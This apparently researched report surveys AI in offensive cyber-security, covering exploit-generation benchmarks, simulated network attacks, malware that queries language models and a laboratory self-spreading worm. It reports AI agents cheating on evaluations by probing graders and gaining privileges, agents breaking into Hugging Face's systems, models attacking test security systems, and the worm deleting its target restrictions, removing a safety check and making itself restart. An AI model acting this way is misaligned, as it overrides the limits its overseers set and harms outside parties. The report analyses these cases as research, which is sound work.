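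Defenders need the same skill to analyse captured malware. In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* introduced a system that takes suspect files apart with decompilers and other tools, assembles the evidence and decides whether each file is malicious. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft unveils Project Ire, an autonomous AI agent that identifies malware* (2025), Microsoft said the system was the first at the company, human or machine, to write a case against a piece of malware strong enough to justify blocking the file automatically.

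Microsoft first tested Project Ire on Windows drivers, programs that let the operating system control hardware. SC Media's *Malware detectable by Microsoft's new Project Ire AI agent* reports that it was 90 per cent accurate in separating malicious from harmless files and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the harmless ones. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils Project Ire, an AI system that automatically detects malware* says it found 90 per cent of the malware. These are different measures, but both articles report few false alarms.

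A second trial used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify. According to ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent*, Project Ire found only about a quarter of the malware in the sample, but about nine in ten of the files it flagged were malicious. SC Media reports that it wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the harmless files.

Project Ire's usefulness depends on how many of the files it checks are malicious. The published rates imply that roughly half the files in the trial were. If a company instead checked 10,000 files, of which 100 were malicious, Project Ire would catch 26 of them and wrongly flag 396 harmless files at the same rates. It therefore makes more sense as a way to reduce the backlog of hard cases awaiting human experts, which is how Microsoft tested it, than as a scanner for everything on a network.

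The malware tasks set by Spence and colleagues provide more recent evidence. An agent had to undo the effects of an infection without damaging the user's own data. GPT-6 Astra averaged 5.72 out of six on the binaries it agreed to analyse, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 2.06, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 0.19. These scores can't be compared with Project Ire's false-alarm rate, because the tasks tested cleaning up after known malware rather than deciding whether a file is malicious. But they suggest that a system built on the newest models could do better than one from 2025, provided that the models' safeguards let defenders use them.

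### Whether spreading requires reverse engineering

The self-spreading prototypes of 2026 suggest that a worm does not need automated reverse engineering. Guan and colleagues gave every machine on their test network at least one familiar kind of weakness, either a publicly documented flaw or the result of misconfiguration, misuse or careless security. Their program also used passwords it found on one machine to enter others. For three flaws disclosed after its language model's training had ended, it relied on public advisories. In all these cases, either somebody else had already analysed the software or no analysis was necessary. The machines in Palisade's experiment were also deliberately vulnerable.

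This evidence applies to networks where such weaknesses are common. The researchers had left a way into every machine, so their experiment can't show how far the program would have spread if the owner had fixed the passwords and every documented flaw, leaving only unpublished ones.

Many of those flaws would be in closed-source software. Spence and colleagues calculate from CISA's catalogue that 46.5 per cent of the vulnerabilities attackers are known to have exploited came from companies that do not release their source code. They also cite Google's finding that more than 48 per cent of the zero-days exploited in 2025 were in proprietary business software.

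These figures measure where the flaws were, so they only roughly indicate how often an attacker needed reverse engineering. Once somebody publishes a flaw in a closed program, others can exploit it without studying the binary, as happened with WannaCry. The zero-day figure is more relevant, but some of those flaws may have been found by trial and error with unusual inputs.

The clearest known case of criminals finding a zero-day with AI involved a popular open-source administration tool, so the attackers could read the source code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the exploit, which its analysts believe criminals developed with a language model and planned to use on a large scale. The flaw came from a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and exploiting it required a valid password. The same analysts saw a group they class as state-sponsored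 asking Google's Gemini model for help finding flaws in router firmware, which shows interest in closed systems but not success.

Even where an attack depends on reverse engineering, the worm need not do it. An author can find the flaw beforehand and release a worm that carries the finished exploit, as older worms did. This approach also suits the abilities of current models. GPT-6 Astra is not an open-weight model, so a worm could not carry a copy of it. Among the open-weight models in the benchmark, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fully solved two of 262 binaries and GLM-5.2 solved none. Kimi K3 is also open-weight and matched the best human analysts on small programs, but it needs far more hardware than the single processor on which the Toronto worm ran its model.

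That could change quickly, since OpenAI's models went from 3.8 per cent with GPT-5.5 to 82.3 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, and open-weight models may follow. A worm that could find a new flaw in closed software on each machine it reached would be much harder to contain than one with a single zero-day. It would still have to fit a capable model and the code of large programs onto the machines it had captured.

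Reverse engineering could be useful sooner for learning from patches. When a company fixes a closed-source program, it distributes a new binary, which anyone can compare with the old one. The functions that changed show roughly where the flaw was. Security researchers have done this for years with conventional tools. A flaw found this way is already known, so it is useful only against machines without the patch.

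Comparing the old and new binaries is worth the effort mainly when the company has said little about what it fixed. If a public advisory describes the flaw in enough detail, as with the three recent flaws in the Toronto experiment, a worm can start from that description. None of the benchmarks above tests this kind of comparison, so they don't measure how much time AI would save an attacker. Any time saved would leave defenders less time to install the patch.

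## How far automated exploit generation has come

An attacker who knows where a flaw is, whether from a patch, an advisory or their own analysis, still needs an exploit that works on the victim's machine. Reports that an AI system has "hacked" a program often leave out how much of the exploit development the system did.

### Four separate tasks

Finding a flaw means picking out code that might let someone do what the system should forbid. The finding may be wrong, because another part of the program may block the dangerous case. So a claim that a model has found hundreds of flaws means little until somebody checks them.

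Triggering a flaw means producing an input that makes the program misbehave, usually by crashing. This proves the flaw exists and outside input can reach it, but an attacker may be unable to do anything worse than crash the program. Fuzzers, conventional tools that feed a program many random or slightly altered inputs, have triggered flaws for decades, and the method doesn't require understanding the code.

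A working exploit gives the attacker something they chose, such as a private file or the ability to run their own code. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) compares the process to a ladder, with a crash on one of the lower rungs and running one's own code at the top. Researchers often test exploit writing with the target's protections switched off. Success then shows that an attacker could control the flaw, but not that the exploit would work on an ordinary, up-to-date machine.

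Modern protections limit what an attacker can gain from software flaws. One places a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses on each run, so an exploit can't rely on fixed locations. Another, called a sandbox, confines a risky part of a program so that whoever takes control of it can't reach the rest. An exploit that gets past these protections on one test machine may still fail on another with a slightly different version of the software. Lee and Brumley did not test for that, or for whether an exploit could evade security software. A worm needs exploits that keep working as it moves between machines, and even a perfect score on their benchmark would not show that the exploits could do so.

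The ladder mainly describes flaws in how programs manage memory, and many other weaknesses take far less work. Exploiting a web application is essentially a single step, according to Lee and Brumley, and an attacker with a stolen password needs no exploit. The Toronto worm relied largely on documented flaws and careless configuration, so low scores on the hardest exploit benchmarks don't rule out a worm.

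### From patch comparison to DARPA's contests

Automated exploit generation is older than language models. In 2008 David Brumley and three colleagues compared Microsoft programs before and after a patch and automatically generated inputs that only the patched version would reject. They succeeded with five programs, in some cases within minutes. Such an input exposes the flaw but does not necessarily give an attacker control.

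Brumley's group at Carnegie Mellon University went further in 2011 with AEG, a system that searched source code for flaws and wrote exploits for them. It produced 16 exploits from 14 open-source projects, including two for previously unreported flaws. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExploitGym* that such systems often relied on strong assumptions, for example that the flaw was of a certain type or that some protections were off.

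Both projects used symbolic execution. Instead of running a program on a particular input, a tool runs it on a symbol that stands for any input, and records what has to be true for the program to take each route. The exam function in the previous section contains this line:

```
if (marks[i] >= 50) passes++;
```

The program can take two routes for a list with a single mark *m*. It counts a pass if *m* ≥ 50 and skips the counting step if *m* < 50. These two inequalities are path conditions. The tool gives each one to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy it, and the solver might return 50 for the first and 49 for the second. Random testing could easily miss those two values. If a later line ran only for marks below 40, a route through both the counting step and that line would require *m* ≥ 50 and *m* < 40. The solver would report that no such mark exists, and the tool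 could ignore that route.

Each independent two-way condition doubles the number of routes through a program, so ten conditions give 1,024 routes and 30 give more than a billion. Real programs have thousands of conditions, many of them inside loops. A tool that solves the conditions along each route can skip some routes, but it may then miss the one with the flaw. It can also merge several routes into one, but this makes the conditions harder to solve. A language model avoids some of this work by reading the code and predicting which routes are worth checking. Its predictions will often be wrong, but it can test them by running the program.

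DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016. Seven automated systems looked for flaws, attacked one another's programs and patched their own without human help. The programs ran on an operating system that DARPA had designed for the contest, which had only seven basic services, compared with hundreds in Linux. Mayhem, built by Brumley's company ForAllSecure, won the final but then came last in a contest against human teams.

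The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software. Together they found 54 of these flaws, or 86 per cent, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. Teams scored points for inputs that triggered flaws and patches that fixed them, so the contest didn't measure whether their systems could write working exploits.

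### What the 2026 benchmarks measured

By spring 2026, models were scoring near the maximum on many existing cyber-security tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that these tests did not show how much OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview differed in their ability to develop exploits. Two harder benchmarks appeared in May.

ExploitGym contains 898 real, already patched flaws from ordinary open-source programs, V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages) and the core of the Linux operating system. Wang and colleagues gave each agent the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. The agent had two hours and one attempt to run its own code on the target and retrieve a secret. The researchers first switched the targets' protections off, then switched them on and repeated the tasks the agents had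 solved.

ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in the V8 browser engine and keeps the engine's protections on. Agents received the patch for each flaw but no input that triggers it. They had 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one command. Lee and Brumley counted the best of three attempts.

| Model | ExploitGym: exploits with protections off, of 898 | ExploitGym: still successful with protections on | ExploitBench: flaw triggered, of 41 | ExploitBench: own code run, of 41 |
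|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 37 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 27 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 13 | 0 |

Most models could trigger many flaws in V8 but not exploit them. GPT-5.5 exploited one of the 41 flaws to run its own code when it used OpenAI's agent software instead of the researchers'. Protections also stopped most exploits that had worked without them, including 71 per cent of Mythos Preview's and 82 per cent of GPT-5.5's.

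With protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 44 per cent of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 17 of 185, or 9 per cent, in ExploitGym. Differences in the benchmarks' design could explain the gap. ExploitBench allowed three attempts and supplied the patch. ExploitGym includes many crashes found by fuzzers, some of which may be impossible to exploit, and nobody has a complete set of solutions to check against. Neither percentage measures the share of all browser flaws an AI system could exploit.

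When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half-hour, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after two hours. GPT-5.5's successful attempts took 50 minutes and cost $23 on average, but each exploit cost about $260 when its failed attempts are included. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview averaged $204 per attempt, or about $1,400 for each flaw on which it ran its own code. At these prices, it is cheap for an author to develop one exploit that works on many machines, but a worm that had to start afresh on every machine would be expensive to run.

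The ExploitGym trials ran with the companies' misuse safeguards off. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88 per cent of attempts before the agent issued any commands, and the remaining attempts failed. Such filters do not stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model.

In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a much higher score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra, just under four months after the benchmark came out. In a separate expert-led assessment, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

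Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI on another evaluation of Astra. It set the model goals on current, real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model met 86 of 226 goals, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database. It also reverse engineered parts of a mobile phone's software and found a flaw that let an app alter text messages it only had permission to read.

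Neither model met any goal in Irregular's most difficult category, and the company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra once took control of a browser's JavaScript engine, but with the sandbox off. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox, but the targets were different, and OpenAI's experts may have set up or guided the work in ways that Irregular's tests did not allow. Together, the results suggest that such attacks are possible but not yet routine. In Irregular's short tests of evading detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and its predecessor 51.

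### Cheating and remembered answers

A high score can mean that a model has seen the answer before. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, as are explanations of how to exploit some of them. Lee and Brumley changed the memory layout between rounds of grading, so a copied exploit with fixed addresses would fail. They found that agents drew on general techniques from their training, as a human specialist would, but they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation.

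The problem is greater for later models, because the benchmark's code and many of its transcripts are now online. OpenAI had this concern about Astra's perfect score, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. It says Astra exploited these to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra also used two zero-days during the test, which it can't have remembered from a published explanation. The leap in ability therefore seems real, even if the 100 per cent score overstates it.

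In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic guarded against memorisation differently, by testing its models on 12 attacks that became public after the models' training data ended. The attacks targeted smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. Given eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview reproduced all 12 in simulation. However, smart contracts have none of a browser's memory protections, so this result is little evidence of whether models can develop the hardest exploits.

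Some caution is also warranted because Anthropic ran the Claude trials for ExploitBench itself, although Lee and Brumley verified the transcripts it gave them. Cheng and colleagues give Mythos Preview's score as 21 of 41 instead of 18 because they include a second set of trials in which the software prompted the model to keep working or to wrap up.

On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret in 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it used a different flaw from the one it had been given. Mythos Preview did the same in 69 of its 226 successes. Wang and colleagues excluded these cases from the main score because the benchmark is meant to measure the exploitation of a particular flaw, though the difference wouldn't matter to an attacker. In a few cases the agent decided that the assigned flaw was useless and searched for another, which is closer to what a worm would have to do.

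Other behaviour was plainly cheating. Lee and Brumley recorded 19 serious cases of agents trying to inspect the grading system or gain extra privileges, none of which earned credit. AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. That month, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

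OpenAI later built a test based on that incident, which gave models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted those systems in 56 per cent of trials without production safeguards, and Astra never did. An agent that breaks out of a test to reach the answers inflates its benchmark score, but it also shows a different kind of hacking skill.

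### AISI's simulated networks

An exploit gives access to one machine, but an attack on a company usually involves many. AISI tests whether models can carry out such attacks from start to finish on simulated networks called cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. By May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in three of ten. So Hutchins's observation that Mythos Preview usually failed on AISI's network was soon out of date.

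AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest of these, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

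Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, a figure that may refer to its fastest run. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

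Zero Energy was easier than a real attack in several respects. Its machines ran automatic security software, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms. AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections, including the one that guards stored login details, because the set did not work well in the simulation. The systems lacked patches issued since September. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach protected systems directly, although AISI had intended them to break into the outer ones first. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance might improve them.

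Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, told organisations not to read the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened company or that it could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. For self-spreading malware, the more important limit is that the models were large, closed ones running on their developer's computers, and the test did not require them to copy themselves anywhere.

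AISI also estimates how fast these abilities are growing. It rates tasks by how long they would take a human expert, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. CyberScoop calls this measure the cyber time horizon. In November 2025 AISI estimated that it was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If models can handle one-hour tasks now, in a year they would handle tasks of almost three hours at the slower rate and nearly six hours at the faster one.

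Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. In May, AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. It added that its figures came from a narrow set of tasks and did not show how the rate would change, when models would reach particular levels of ability, or how they would perform against defended company networks. The December result only partly addresses performance against defended networks, because nobody was defending Zero Energy in real time.

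Open-weight models matter more to a worm's author than closed ones, and they are catching up. In July, AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It found one open-weight model about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 had produced 15 exploits from 898 flaws, and none worked against the protections. If the gap stays constant, open-weight models could match GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027. They would probably still be much too large to run on most of the machines a worm could capture.

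### A zero-day that criminals probably developed with AI

Benchmarks show only what models can do in a test. The best evidence of what criminals do with them is still the case from the previous section, the administration-tool zero-day that Google disclosed in May 2026. The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid password bypass two-factor authentication, the extra check (such as a code sent to a phone) that many sites require after the password.

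Google Threat Intelligence Group has "high confidence" that an AI model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, though it does not think the model was Google's Gemini. It bases this on the script, which had neat, textbook-like formatting, an invented severity score for a flaw that had no official score, and many explanatory comments, which criminals rarely write in code for their own use.

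This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google argues that a model found the flaw too, because it was a kind that language models are suited to finding. The developer had written an exception that contradicted the program's own security rule. Fuzzers look for crashes and would probably miss this contradiction, whereas a model can read the code and notice that it conflicts with the developer's apparent intent.

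Flaws of this type also avoid the upper half of the ladder. Unpredictable memory addresses do not protect a program that correctly follows faulty instructions. The exploit required a password, which would have limited its use on its own, but this would be less of a limit for a program that collects passwords as it spreads, as the Toronto worm did. Google worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw and believes it may have stopped the attack before it began.

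The same analysts saw a North Korean group, APT45, send a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. This may matter more than a zero-day, since most attacks use known vulnerabilities.

### The time left for patching

The danger from a known vulnerability depends on whether attackers have an exploit before organisations install the patch. The security firm Mandiant calculated that the average time from patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. In Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches, however, organisations took a median of 32 days to patch known vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting in equipment at the edge of company networks, such as firewalls. Organisations fully fixed only 54 per cent of these vulnerabilities over the year.

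These figures cover different years and different sets of flaws, so we can't simply subtract one from the other. Mandiant's average also includes only flaws that somebody exploited, and attackers never use most published flaws. The gap is still wide enough that a typical organisation would often be exposed for weeks.

AI can't explain most of the fall in Mandiant's figure, which happened before models could do this work. As late as February 2026, one of the best available models managed only 15 exploits on ExploitGym with protections off. But AI could shorten the remaining days to hours and let attackers exploit flaws that weren't previously worth the effort. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview started from the patch and took about two hours on average in the runs where it got beyond V8's sandbox. An attacker would still have to make the exploit reliable and find machines it works on.

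The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in internet-connected systems "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Few will manage that for every system, since a rushed patch can break something the business depends on. Haigh therefore also advises taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and taking old ones offline if nobody can patch or monitor them.

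## Whether rewriting its own code helps malware survive

A patch can keep malware out of a machine, but it does not remove a copy already there. Defenders have to find that copy before they can delete it, and for a long time they mainly looked for patterns in its code. Malware authors have been changing those patterns for almost forty years. A language model could make the changes more varied, though Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who halted WannaCry, thinks this would make very little difference.

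### From encrypted viruses to metamorphic ones

Early antivirus scanners searched files for short sequences of bytes found in a known virus and in nothing else. An analyst needed only one copy of the virus to pick out such a sequence. Every customer's scanner could then recognise any other copy that contained the same sequence.

Encrypted viruses appeared in the late 1980s, and Cascade was one of the first. They kept most of their code scrambled with a key that varied between copies, so most of the file looked different each time. But a processor can't run scrambled code, so each virus also needed a short readable routine to unscramble the rest, and scanners looked for that routine instead.

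Polymorphic viruses vary the unscrambling routine too. Mark Washburn, an American programmer, wrote one of the first around 1990 to show that scanners could not rely on fixed patterns forever. Soon afterwards a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a ready-made component that let other authors make their viruses polymorphic without understanding the method.

Antivirus companies countered polymorphic viruses by having scanners run suspect programs inside a simulated computer, wait for them to unscramble themselves, and then search for an ordinary signature. This worked well because a polymorphic virus has to unscramble itself before it can do anything else, and the unscrambled code is the same in every copy, however much the outside varies.

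A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole program into different instructions with the same effect each time it copies itself, so it has no constant core to find. As a harmless example, the exam function in the section on reverse engineering could test for "at least 50" or "more than 49", which mean the same for whole numbers. Thirty independent choices of that kind would give more than a billion versions of one program.

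Metamorphic viruses were hard to write and remained uncommon. About nine-tenths of the code in Simile, a virus from 2002, was for rewriting itself. Most criminals preferred to disguise their malware on their own computers before sending it out.

A language model could replace much of the code that Simile carried to rewrite itself, because it can rewrite almost any program on request. Akamai, which sells security services, argues in *AI Malware: How Threat Actors Leverage LLMs* that attackers can now produce variants continuously and overwhelm tools that depend on signatures. That may be true, but few security products still depend on signatures alone.

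### How detection moved towards behaviour

A behavioural detector records what a program does, such as which files it opens, which other programs it starts and which machines it contacts. A program that encrypts thousands of documents in a few minutes is probably ransomware, whatever its code looks like.

A signature can stop a file before it runs, but a behavioural detector has to let the program start and may react only after some damage. It can also mistake harmless programs for malware, since backup software reads thousands of files too. Security products therefore use both methods, with signatures efficiently catching malware that somebody has already analysed and behavioural rules catching some of the rest.

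Independent laboratories have tested how much malware security products catch when they do not recognise the file. For several years AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing organisation, cut products off from updates and then exposed them to malware that had appeared since. If a product did not recognise a file, the testers ran the file to see whether the product would block its behaviour. Some products stopped far more than others, so the protection a victim gets from behavioural detection depends heavily on the product. These tests used new malware in general and did not compare a program with rewritten versions of itself.

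### Four programs that call a language model

Since 2025, researchers have reported several pieces of malware that query a language model while they run. These programs use the models for quite different purposes, though news coverage has often treated them as one trend towards self-modifying malware.

| Program | First public report | What the model did | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|
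| PromptSteal (also called Lamehug) | 17 July 2025 | Wrote commands to collect information and copy documents | Used against Ukrainian government bodies |
| PromptFlux | 5 November 2025 | Rewrote the program's own code | Experimental |
| HonestCue | 12 February 2026 | Wrote code to fetch and start another program | Probably a proof of concept |
| PromptSpy | 19 February 2026 | Worked out where to tap on a phone's screen | No confirmed victims |

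PromptFlux is the only one of the four designed to rewrite itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group found it in early June 2025. The malware used Google's Gemini model to produce new versions of its code that antivirus software would not recognise, and one variant was meant to rewrite itself every hour. It also tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, which makes it more like a worm than the other three.

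However, PromptFlux was unfinished. The self-update function was switched off in one version, and another feature limited requests to Gemini. Google saw no sign that PromptFlux could compromise a device or a network. The file names suggest that a criminal hoped to trick a wide range of people into opening it, but Google could not identify the author. Google did not report whether any of the rewritten versions worked or got past a scanner.

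PromptSteal reached real targets. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, first reported it publicly in an alert, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). Google later chose the name PromptSteal, and MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, treats PromptSteal and LAMEHUG as the same program.

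According to CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), the attackers posed as a ministry official and emailed the program to government bodies from a hijacked account. The program collected details of each computer and copied documents, using commands generated by an open-weight model that it reached through Hugging Face's online service. It ran these commands without checking them.

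PromptSteal's requests to the model used fixed wording, so its developers could have written the commands in advance. It is not clear what they gained by using a model. Google Threat Intelligence Group later found versions with disguised code, which it took as evidence that the developers were still working on the program. CERT-UA linked the attacks with moderate confidence to APT28, a group controlled by Russian special services, while Google named the group without that reservation. Neither said how many computers the program infected.

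HonestCue also didn't rewrite its own code. Google Threat Intelligence Group first saw it in September 2025 and found that it used Gemini to write a short program that downloaded and started other malware. All the samples came from one user of VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. Google concluded that one person or a small group with modest skills was probably still testing the idea, and reported no victims.

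In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that HonestCue requests changes to its own code to escape signature detection. That description matches the first report on PromptFlux and contradicts the first report on HonestCue. A table in the same update still describes both programs as the original reports did, so the group probably confused the two in that sentence. HonestCue should not count as a second case of malware that rewrites itself.

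PromptSpy runs on Android phones and gives its operators remote control of them. The Slovak security company ESET announced its discovery on 19 February 2026, according to The Next Web's *When malware learns to think*. ESET found that the program used Gemini for one small task, keeping itself pinned in the phone's list of recent apps so that it would be harder to close. The steps for pinning an app differ between makes of phone, so PromptSpy sends Gemini a description of the screen and gets back instructions on where to tap. It can therefore adapt to an unfamiliar phone without changes to its code.

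ESET had not seen PromptSpy on any of its customers' phones and thought it might be a proof of concept. But ESET also found a website that had probably distributed the program and a fake bank page aimed at people in Argentina, so it could not rule out real victims.

Google Threat Intelligence Group examined PromptSpy again for its May update and took it more seriously. The group pointed out that the goal given to Gemini is separate from the fixed instructions, so the developers could use the same mechanism for other tasks. It presented the program as a sign of "a shift toward autonomous attack orchestration", which is a judgement about what the design would allow. Pinning the app is still the only specific task for Gemini that either company has described.

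In real operations, attackers have used AI to change how malware looks, but they did so before releasing it. Google found two such programs, Canfail and Longstream, in suspected Russian attacks on Ukrainian organisations. Both contain a lot of harmless filler code, probably written by a language model. Longstream, for example, checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. In Canfail, the model's comments identify the unused code, which would have made the program easier to analyse.

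### Why a commercial model is a weak point

A program that calls a commercial model needs an access key, which the provider can cancel. Google disabled the accounts behind both PromptFlux and PromptSpy. If every copy carries the same key, cancelling it affects all of them at once, much as registering one web address did with WannaCry. Without a working key, PromptFlux could no longer rewrite itself, and PromptSteal would have no commands to run.

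Whoever runs the victim's network can also see a machine contacting a model provider, though they usually can't read the requests because they are encrypted. This contact looks odd if the machine has no reason to use AI, but much less so in a company whose staff use the same service all day.

The provider can read the requests. Since the programs above word theirs the same way each time, a provider that has seen one sample can search for that wording in other customers' requests. It can also train its model to refuse them, as Google says it did after finding PromptFlux. This works less well when a request looks innocent. Google noted that HonestCue's request would probably not seem malicious to anyone who did not know what the code was for.

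Attackers have started to work around these weaknesses. PromptSpy can receive a new key from its operators, but it then depends on a control server, which defenders can find and block. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) describes a Windows program, ClosedQuorum, that works without one. It queries four commercial models and uses their votes to choose its next step from a fixed menu. According to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), the program can keep running if one of the services fails.

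Cisco Talos, the security research group that found ClosedQuorum, has not seen it work against a real target. The copy it examined contained dummy keys, so the researchers had to infer how the malware works from its code. They have built a tool that looks for traces of AI in malware, such as requests written into the program and the addresses of model providers. Malware that uses a model to vary its code may therefore give defenders a new way to recognise it.

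Attackers can also use other people's accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a black market in stolen access keys, where the victims pay for the attackers' requests. But Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google considers the price of good models and powerful computers one of the main barriers to criminal use of AI.

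Attackers can avoid the provider by running an open-weight model. SiliconANGLE reports that Google saw suspected activity by UNC6508, an allegedly Chinese group, that involved running open-weight models inside compromised cloud systems. The Toronto worm used the same approach on its test network. The attacker needs to take over machines with suitable processors, and their owners may notice a language model running on them.

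In September 2026, Google said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets. Its next update, in November, was titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, so the September statement may already be out of date.

### The Toronto worm's changes to its own code

The best evidence that a program can usefully change its own code comes from the laboratory. The Toronto worm edited itself after some failed attempts, without being told to.

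Some of the edits removed restrictions that Guan and colleagues had built in. One restriction was a list of machines the worm was not allowed to attack, and the worm sometimes deleted its next target from the list. Another was a safety check meant to stop anyone from accidentally starting the program outside the laboratory. A bug in the check made new copies shut down on certain operating systems. The worm read the error message, found the code responsible and removed the check, and the copy then started.

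The researchers had expected that the worm might interfere with anything it could reach, so instead of relying on these restrictions, they contained it with barriers that ran on the computers hosting the virtual machines, where it had no access. The worm never got past those barriers.

The worm's activity log was part of its own code, which a copy could alter, so a separate program checked every machine for signs of the worm after each experiment. An experimenter who relied only on a self-modifying program's own records could get the wrong results, even if the program altered them only by accident.

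Guan and colleagues write that the worm changed its code to bypass "local security controls". The test machines had no antivirus software, and the examples in the paper involve the researchers' own safeguards. These examples are evidence of self-repair, which could help a worm start on more machines, but they don't show whether rewriting its code would hide it.

In two runs, the worm also set the operating system to restart it if somebody stopped it, which nobody had asked it to do either. It used ordinary operating system features, as malware has for decades, and did not need to rewrite itself. Being able to restart could matter more for survival than a new appearance, but the researchers removed these arrangements when they found them and did not test how long a copy would have lasted.

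### How errors accumulate over repeated rewrites

Editing one faulty check is much easier than repeatedly rewriting a whole program. Conventional metamorphic malware follows fixed rules that are supposed to leave the program's function unchanged. A language model can vary the code more, but without any guarantee that the program will still do the same thing. Guan and colleagues found that small models write brittle code, so the researchers supplied ready-made tools for the most common jobs instead of having the model write everything.

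Suppose each rewrite has a 95 per cent chance of preserving everything the program needs. Suppose also that each new version replaces the last one, that a broken version can't recover, and that errors are independent. The chance that a line of versions still works after *n* rewrites is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times:

| Rewrites | Still working if each rewrite is 95% reliable | Still working if each rewrite is 99% reliable |
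|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 168 (hourly for a week) | 0.02% | 18% |

If each rewrite has a 95 per cent chance of producing a working program, nearly two-thirds of the malware's lineages will have failed after 20 rewrites. A program that rewrote itself every hour, as one variant of PromptFlux was meant to, would reach that point in less than a day. After a week, about one lineage in 5,500 would still work. The 95 per cent figure is invented, and nobody has published the real one for malware of this kind.

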